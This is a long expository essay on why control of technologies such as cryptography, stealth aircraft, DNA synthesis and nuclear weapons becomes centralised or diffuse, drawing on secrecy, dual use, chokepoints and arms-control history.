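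A study by Bronk found that China, which had copied Russian fighters, was building a clear technical lead over Russia in most aspects of combat aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. Gilli and Gilli had earlier cited China's trouble in reproducing those fighters as further support for their thesis.

These developments weaken Gilli and Gilli's forecast that China would not erode American superiority any time soon. Their explanation holds up better, because even with stolen designs China needed decades, many billions of dollars and much trial and error. Engines are still a difficulty. *J-35A marks 2nd anniversary of its debut* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a second stealth fighter as not yet having the full version of its engine. Complexity seems to have delayed a large and determined country by ten to twenty years, and it may keep out most smaller ones for much longer.

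### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography is a good test of secrecy because intelligence agencies guarded the knowledge, and they are unusually good at keeping secrets. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. *Public-key cryptography* removes this need. The recipient publishes one key for encoding messages and keeps a related key private for decoding them.

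James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, reportedly in a single evening. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all three results secret until 1997.

Academics found the same methods within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public keys in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a more general form of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ lost exclusive control without a leak, because other people could solve the same problem.

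A small example shows how little there was to copy. Multiplying the prime numbers 3 and 11 gives 33. The public key consists of 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To encode the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. To decode 31, the recipient raises it to the power of 7 and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 4. The 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore work out the private key. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split their product on an ordinary computer.

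A mathematician could discover this method without a laboratory, and a programmer could learn it from a few pages. Writing secure encryption software takes experience, but users don't need any, because they can copy a program that an expert has written. The laser builders had no such way to copy an expert's work. Keeping the method secret was also impractical once banks and computer companies wanted encryption, because strangers can exchange coded messages only if they all have the same method.

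The US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by treating it as a weapon under export law. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that used public keys, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export.

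American companies generally had to limit the encryption in software they sold abroad to 40-bit keys, of which there are only about a trillion. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one by trying possible keys on about 120 computers for eight days. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

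These controls had some effect. Many ordinary users outside the United States had weak encryption in the 1990s because it came with their American browser, although anyone determined to get strong encryption could.

Another secret from the same period lasted much longer. By 1974, IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, later called *differential cryptanalysis*, and they designed the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used American cipher, to resist it. They kept quiet about the attack at the request of the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart. The cipher's design was public, including the numbers it used, but IBM did not explain why it had chosen them. The attack remained secret until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Mathematical knowledge can therefore stay secret for many years, but its owner can't count on outsiders failing to find it.

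### When secrecy matters

Secrecy usually delays the spread of a technology only until outsiders steal the knowledge or discover it themselves. It can prevent the spread when they can do neither. From the seventh century, the Byzantine Empire used Greek fire, a burning liquid that its ships sprayed at enemies. Bulgarian forces captured a supply of it in the early ninth century, along with 36 of the devices that sprayed it, but there is no record that they ever used it. The historian Alex Roland argued that the Byzantines divided the knowledge so that few people understood the whole weapon. The Byzantines eventually lost the secret.

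A delay in copying can also keep a rival from ever catching up if the leader keeps improving. Suppose a rival needs twenty years to copy a weapon. If the leader replaces it every ten years, the rival's copy is always two generations old. If the leader waits thirty years, the rival has an equal weapon for ten years. The F-22 has been in service since 2005 without a successor, which has given China time to catch up.

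The clearest test of whether secrecy is centralising control of a technology is what happens when the secrecy ends. When Origin announced its laser, seven British laboratories took it up within eighteen months, so classification had probably been preventing them from doing so earlier. China still needed many years to build a comparable aircraft after it obtained designs of American stealth fighters, so secrecy had contributed much less to American control of stealth than industrial capacity and experience had.

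Centralised control also makes secrecy easier. A government that employs nearly everyone who works on a subject can forbid them all to publish. Before the 1970s, intelligence agencies came close to this in cryptography, partly because few other organisations needed codes. Once businesses needed them too, mathematicians outside the agencies had a reason to work on the subject, and GCHQ's rules didn't apply to them.

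Control can be central without secrecy. The US government controls GPS, for example, but publishes its signal specifications. A leader with other advantages may even be the most open. Among the British laboratories building the TEA laser, Grimbledon was the most advanced and shared its knowledge most freely, while the smaller university laboratories withheld information because they feared that better-equipped rivals would use their ideas first.

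## Dual use, danger and scarce inputs

Intelligence agencies lost control of cryptography partly because banks and computer companies wanted codes too. Cryptography is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military value. Civilian customers spread control of such a technology by paying for its development and training people outside the state, but its military value gives the state a reason to license it, buy it up or seize it.

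Control of American radio centralised and then spread within six years. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson had the navy take over commercial wireless stations and made amateurs shut down their sets. The navy hoped to keep its monopoly in peacetime, but Congress did not agree, and the owners got their stations back in 1920. Broadcasting then became popular, and by early 1923 more than 500 stations had licences. A government at war can take over a few dozen ship-to-shore stations fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble taking over radio once millions of voters listened every evening.

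Biotechnology is now the subject of a similar contest. In June 2026 the US Department of War put WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for American drug makers, on its list of "Chinese military companies". A listing bars the department from buying a company's services, even through third parties. WuXi denied the military link and sued, and the department took it off the list after a court granted a preliminary injunction in August. In October the Treasury proposed to ban certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. But American drug makers cannot quickly replace their Chinese contractors, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), so civilian demand limits how fast the government can cut these ties.

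### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Nearly every technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone predicts little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces it with two properties and uses them to explain when states manage to agree on arms control. Such agreements can keep a technology in few hands, as the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is meant to do.

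*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses need different factories and methods, where and how states deploy the equipment, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a satellite with a net for clearing debris looks much like one for capturing enemy satellites.

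*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends partly on the cost of each additional unit. Drones are highly integrated because commercial competition made small ones cheap, and armies and companies then found more and more uses for them. Nuclear technology has few uses, though important ones, and is mostly separate from the rest of the military and the economy.

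States that sign a treaty want to catch cheats without giving away their own secrets. If the military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, they need inspectors to look closely. If the technology is everywhere, the inspectors will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty. The two properties combine as follows:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, since states need little inspection and risk little from it. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Moderate prospects. States watch from outside or restrict where inspectors go. Example: warships |
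| Hard to tell apart | Moderate prospects. States need intrusive inspection but can tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone", where states need inspections that they can't safely allow. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. Both episodes in the top left cell produced agreements. Many of the sixteen in the top right also produced agreements, eight of which had no inspections. Of the six in the bottom left, states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. Only one of the five in the dead zone produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system for checking compliance.

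Technologies that changed category are the most informative, because the same two superpowers were negotiating before and after the change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

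Space technology moved in the other direction. In 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because early satellites were easy to identify. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many tasks. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

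Between these negotiations, spy satellites also improved and the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets rather than to better cameras. A harder problem is that officials who don't want a treaty may use verification as an excuse. But in 1987, while their anti-satellite talks were failing, the superpowers agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, with intrusive inspections. Hostility between them therefore can't explain why only one negotiation succeeded.

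The dead zone is less of an obstacle to a government acting at home, because it does not have to fear that its own inspectors are spies. It still has to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their theory, though a supplier's government can restrict these without anyone's agreement. They expected AI to fall in the dead zone and suggested that states might agree on how they use it instead of on who may have it. But other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

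### The argument from danger

People often argue that a dangerous technology belongs in few hands. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A single misuse can do great harm.
2. The number of people who might misuse the technology grows with the number who have access to it.
3. Therefore access must be limited.

The risk grows with numbers much as it does for a secret that many people know. If each of N users has the same small, independent chance p of misusing the technology, the chance of at least one misuse is:

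1 − (1 − p)^N

If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing a technology, the chance of at least one misuse is 0.1 percent with a thousand users, 63 percent with a million, and nearly 100 percent with ten million. Cutting access from ten million people to one million would prevent nine-tenths of the expected misuses, which helps a lot if each does limited harm. But it would still leave a 63 percent chance of at least one misuse, which is far too high if a single misuse would be a catastrophe.

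A supplier can check who its customers are as well as limit how many it has. If checks reduced p to one in a hundred million, ten million people could have access with about a 10 percent chance of misuse. The argument therefore supports screening users as well as limiting their number, and these two approaches lead to very different industries.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its strongest form in 2019. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Physics happens to make bombs much harder to build than that, but nobody knew this in advance.

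Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some level of technology unless it leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would cause devastation even at great cost to themselves.

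He concluded that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would take far more preventive policing and global governance than exist now. In one version he described, everybody wears a device that continuously records sound and video. He did not claim that the world is vulnerable, or recommend building such a system straight away.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the premise that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or the other usual examples. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that planning around extreme and unlikely scenarios leads to poor policy. Past data can't rule out a black ball, since the hypothesis is that the next invention may be unlike earlier ones. But Hanson's objection does count against giving up liberties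 now on the ground that the trend is already clear.

Others reply that wide access helps defenders too. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and within days companies had designed vaccines without needing a sample of the virus. Many laboratories could work on the problem because the tools were common. But defence can still be slow. More than a million people had died before the first vaccines reached the public that December.

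A society can also prepare for attacks it fails to prevent. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. She considers checks on DNA orders necessary, but only one measure among many. Such preparation weakens the first premise, because the same misuse would do less harm.

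The most serious objection is that the few who keep access may be dangerous themselves. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. No terrorist group has come close to a programme of that size. Police with enough power to stop every individual attack could also stop every protest, and people have raised the same worry about guarding plutonium. Bostrom acknowledged this risk, but his conclusion follows only if devastation by small groups is more likely or worse than what a government with such powers might do.

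### What gives control its grip

Even if the argument from danger succeeds, it gives a reason for central control but no way to achieve it. In Bostrom's example of home-made nuclear bombs, the reason is extremely strong, but control would be almost impossible because everybody would have the materials. Danger alone is therefore a poor predictor of centralised control.

Governments control a technology through things they can find and count, such as large plants and scarce inputs. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and training a frontier AI model requires advanced chips that very few companies can make. When there are few suppliers, a government can license each one instead of monitoring all their customers.

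A chokepoint is useful to a government only if the suppliers are few enough to police or are all under one government's law. The suppliers must also be able to go without the sales for longer than the buyers can go without the input.

Control over a scarce input can weaken at one stage of production and persist at another, as it did with China's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. In 2010 China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply. Japanese importers reported that shipments stopped that September, during a dispute over a boat collision near contested islands. Japan then helped finance an Australian producer, other mines opened, and by 2020 China's share of mining had dropped to about 60 percent. But China still did around 90 percent of the refining. When it began to require export licences for several rare earths and magnets in April 2025, some carmakers abroad had to stop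 production lines within weeks.

### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis is a good test of the argument from danger because it is cheap, useful to thousands of laboratories, and potentially dangerous. DNA stores genetic instructions as a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. A synthesis company builds whatever sequence a customer orders, usually through a website, and mails it to them. NIST, the American standards institute, describes the technology in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* as both fundamental to the country's biotechnology and dual use.

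Around 2000, a synthetic gene cost roughly $10 a base. By 2010 the price was well under a dollar, and by the late 2010s some suppliers charged less than ten cents. The price of a 1,000-base gene therefore fell from about $10,000 to under $100, which is within the budget of a student project.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and that private organisations took the first steps against misuse. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered parts of the smallpox genome by mail. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* notes that obtaining such parts is only one step in a difficult task. Many people who could afford the DNA still lack the tacit knowledge to use it in an attack, so there are far fewer possible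 attackers than customers.

Suppliers responded by *screening* orders. They compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and if one looks worrying, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Members of an industry consortium agreed on a common procedure. Jason Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. Companies like his have asked the government to regulate them because a rule that binds every supplier would remove that advantage.

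Some policy analysts once preferred voluntary guidelines to regulation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. The worry was reasonable, but voluntary screening has the weakness that Gammack describes, and the American government has since moved towards making screening mandatory.

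It has done so mostly through research money. A 2024 framework told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. On November 5, 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new rules. Grant holders may buy only from certified suppliers, who must check their customers, screen every order of 50 bases or more, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening systems and maintain the list of worrying sequences. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

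The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to. The rules in late 2026 were as follows:

| Measure | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's procedure | Voluntary | Companies that join |
| White House policy of November 2026 | Phased in until October 2027 | Federal life-science grant holders and their suppliers |
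| Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending | Suppliers generally, if Congress adopts NTI's proposal to merge and extend them |
| California's AB 1864 | Law since September 30, 2026 | Suppliers and equipment makers in California |

The Californian law may have little force. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) lists the bill as passed. According to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), the May 2026 version set a maximum penalty of $1,000 and required companies to follow the 2024 federal framework, which the White House has since replaced. Even a strict state law would not stop suppliers outside California from serving customers outside California.

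The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio regards synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target for 2030 that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers. Synthetic DNA is an unusual chokepoint because it has many suppliers, and one careless company can undo the others' screening. Gronvall also notes that ordering DNA is not the only way to alter an organism. Screening can therefore make misuse harder, but it doesn't give anyone the power over biotechnology that China has over rare earths.

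*Benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory, weaken the chokepoint further. Laboratories have had machines for making short strands since the 1980s, and newer ones are easier to use. A company that sells DNA can refuse each order, but once it has sold a machine it normally can't control what the owner makes. The November policy is meant to restore that control by requiring new machines bought with federal grants to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Such a machine usually depends on an outside system to work, as a GPS receiver depends on satellites.

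However, many machines are already in laboratories, and according to 王, the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. NIST also has much to do in under a year, with no guarantee of enough money.

American rules may still reach suppliers abroad, because foreign companies that want to sell to American grant holders will have to meet them. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* put the American share of the world synthetic biology market at roughly 40 percent. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to this market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, and also describes initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Screening would suit a technology in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, because suppliers can check orders without any state letting foreign inspectors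 into its laboratories, but it would not stop a government from making DNA for its own weapons programme.

Control of DNA synthesis is still diffuse, but the new policy centralises the decision about which sequences a supplier must treat as dangerous. NIST will make that decision for federally funded science in the United States, but private buyers can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

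## Why few states have nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires a *fissile material*, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which very few governments have ever been able to produce in quantity. Synthetic DNA, by contrast, comes from many suppliers. The difficulty of making fissile material is much of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons, but several states that could have built them chose not to.

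### The cost of the first bombs

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the spending as follows:

| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly enriching uranium) | 1,188 | 63 |
| Hanford, Washington (making plutonium) | 390 | 21 |
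| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5 |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (designing the bomb) | 74 | 4 |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4 |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2 |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1 |

About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced fissile material (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the Senate in November 1945 that obtaining the material had been harder than building the bomb. German scientists understood the physics almost as well, according to Wellerstein, but Germany never came close to producing the material on an industrial scale.

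The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, and only a few thousand of them worked at Los Alamos. Because turnover was so high, Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945.

Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending went on building plants rather than running them, and the plants could keep producing after the war. Brookings calculates an average of $5 billion in 1996 prices for each of the four bombs made by August 1945, but most of that was fixed cost, so the average is a poor guide to what a fifth bomb would have cost.

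In 1942 nobody knew which method of making bomb fuel would work, so the US government paid for three ways of enriching uranium as well as reactors to make plutonium. The three enrichment plants cost just over $1 billion, more than half of the Manhattan Project's total. A later government that knew plutonium would work could skip these plants and spend much less.

### Born classified

Congress refused to let the navy keep its monopoly of radio after the First World War, but it made atomic energy a state monopoly after the Second. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Manhattan Project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the owner of all fissile material in the country and could lend some to researchers, but never enough for a weapon. Only the Commission could own a plant big enough to make a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time, though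 companies could run its plants under contract. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and compensated their owners.

Controlling knowledge was harder. An early draft of the Act would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but legislators couldn't draw a clear line between the two. The final version created the category *Restricted Data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publishing the data was safe. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

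Government information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", or secret from the moment it exists, as *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains. The rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home could break the law by showing it to a friend.

The government has seldom had to enforce this rule in court against private citizens. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium when the Commission asked them to. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused to withdraw an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government obtained an injunction but dropped the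 case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

The Act gave the US government firm control at home, where it owned the plants and paid most of the experts. But the Act also ended collaboration with British scientists, who had helped to start the Manhattan Project and had worked at Los Alamos. Britain then built its own bomb.

### The end of the monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, sooner than many American officials had expected. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had predicted that the Soviet Union would need up to twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

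Groves was relying partly on a chokepoint in the supply of uranium. During the war, the United States and Britain had arranged to buy nearly all the uranium from the Belgian Congo, the richest known source, and he believed the Soviet Union had little good ore. But Soviet prospectors found uranium in Central Asia, and the Red Army occupied mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

The Soviet Union also had spies. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

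It is hard to say how much time Fuchs's espionage saved. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Fuchs's information did not greatly reduce the number of experiments his team had to do, though he had an obvious interest in crediting his own scientists. The historian David Holloway estimated that it saved one or two years. MacKenzie notes in *Knowing Machines* that Fuchs's documents and the official American history published in August 1945 gave the Soviet team the confidence to try fewer methods at once. So espionage probably saved a good deal of money on failed approaches, but the Soviet Union still had to build an atomic industry.

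### What the documents left out

A complete description of a working bomb was not enough to build one quickly. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from documents. It argues that if every designer retired without training a successor, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

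Part of the evidence comes from interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these could not replace human judgement. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the yield of a test explosion came within 25 percent of it. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Their testimony is useful on advanced weapons, but they had a professional interest in emphasising the need for human judgement, since their laboratories had long resisted a ban on nuclear tests.

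The rest of the evidence came from the history of other national programmes. If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been faster than the first. MacKenzie's chronology shows that they were slower:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Known help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Documents from Fuchs |
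| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Its own Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A few papers left by Soviet advisers |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

Britain is the most informative case because it had both written knowledge and experienced people. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would let Britain copy the American bomb. But none of them had worked on every part of it, and knowing what a component should look like was not enough to make it. A 1944 plan provided for fewer than 400 staff for all British atomic research. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The bomb Britain tested differed significantly from the one it had meant to copy.

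Livermore, founded in 1952, is only weak evidence for the argument. Its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a weapon, and their first two tests failed, one of them leaving the tower that had held the bomb still standing. But they had deliberately tried something new, so we can learn little from their failures about how hard it was to copy an existing design.

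The dates in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to build the industry that made its fissile material, and most had much less money than the United States. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all tested a bomb within a year of having enough material for it. So although design work needed far more people than anyone had planned, it doesn't seem to have delayed the first tests much. MacKenzie also acknowledges that every country's first test apparently succeeded, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi added that they could not rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they were prepared to take short cuts.

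### Two forecasts

Orwell expected in 1945 that only three or four countries would be able to make the bomb. By March 1963, four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. China became the fifth in 1964. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal.

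The nine states that now have nuclear weapons are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up within five years.

Orwell's forecast was too low because he treated the bomb's cost as fixed. Knowledge of which methods worked made it cheaper, and economic growth made it easier to afford. Kennedy's forecast was too high. More and more countries became able to build a bomb, as he expected, but most of them didn't build one. He gave his warning while arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and the superpowers agreed on a partial ban that August. His forecast may therefore have helped to prevent the spread it predicted, although a test ban could hardly account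 for the whole difference.

### The centrifuge

If a lack of fissile material keeps most states from having nuclear weapons, a cheaper way to make it should increase the number of nuclear states. The gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate its lighter and heavier forms, provides a test of this. Engineers developed the basic version in the 1960s, and it can replace the enormous plants at Oak Ridge.

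Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted imports. He estimated that a plant able to supply one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). The largest wartime enrichment plant cost about $8 billion in 2012 prices. That plant was built for a much larger output, so comparing the two figures exaggerates how much cheaper enrichment became, but even a medium-sized company could afford the plant Kemp described.

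Kemp based his argument on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Fourteen had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and he concluded that access to technology had stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. His conclusion directly challenges *supply-side* policy, which tries to stop the spread of weapons by restricting exports of equipment and knowledge. Kemp thought governments might have to concentrate instead on why states want the bomb.

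Export controls failed to stop the spread of centrifuge technology. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how it passed from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home. His network later sold equipment to the other three countries.

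But his customers' difficulties suggest that technical barriers still matter. Libya had oil money and crates of centrifuge parts, but never enriched a useful amount of uranium and gave up in 2003. Iran began its work in the mid-1980s and took about twenty years to enrich uranium in a working set of centrifuges. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that successful weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about seventeen. He blamed the slowdown on rulers who interfered with their own scientists. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* likewise lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the things a state needs.

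Kemp's fourteen countries show that a government can get centrifuges to work with a small team, but not that it can run thousands of them reliably, turn the enriched uranium into a weapon and keep the whole project secret. His $20 million figure covers only the enrichment plant. The centrifuge seems to have greatly lowered the entry cost without making the bomb easy for a badly run state to build.

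Technical barriers are an even weaker explanation for why some well-run states have no nuclear weapons. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have enriched uranium for decades, and none has built a bomb.

### Capable states without the bomb

Ability and motive together predict who has the bomb much better than either does alone. The following table sorts some states by their industrial strength when they faced the choice, and by whether they made a lasting attempt:

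| | Made a lasting attempt | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong industry | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and France succeeded | Canada, Japan, West Germany |
| Weak industry | China, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded; Libya and Iraq failed | Most other states |

Canada, Japan and West Germany had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not, so technical features alone cannot explain which states have them. Motive alone cannot explain it either, because Libya and Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and failed to build them. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory also fails to explain why some states with the capacity never tried.

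Alliances explain much of the restraint among rich states. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for a bomb. It could also threaten to withdraw its support, as it did in the 1970s over South Korea's programme. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a reactor that could have supplied plutonium. But alliances do not explain every case. Britain and France were American allies when they tested their first bombs, and President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to save Paris. Sweden belonged to no alliance and still gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s.

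A hostile neighbour with the bomb is a strong motive to build one. India began its work on nuclear explosives around the time of China's test. Pakistan started its programme after losing a war to India in 1971 and sped it up after India's test in 1974. A government's reasons for having the bomb can also change while the technology stays the same, as they did in South Africa, which gave up its bombs when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and white rule was ending.

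The features of nuclear weapons explain why all nine owners are states. No company or terrorist group has produced its own fissile material, and a government could seize the plant of any company that tried. Within each state, control remains in the rigid chain of command that Winner described.

### International control

If large plants and scarce uranium make a technology easy to control, the best time to put the atomic bomb under international control was 1946. Only one state had the bomb, very few known mines yielded rich uranium ore, and making fissile material required huge factories that would be hard to hide.

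In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the mine to the enrichment plant. The authority would also inspect countries for secret atomic work. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning long before it could build many bombs. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

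The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should act first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of controls was working. The Soviet Union wanted all states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Stalin was already building his own bomb, and the American plan would have stopped him while letting the United States keep its weapons for some time and its expertise permanently. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

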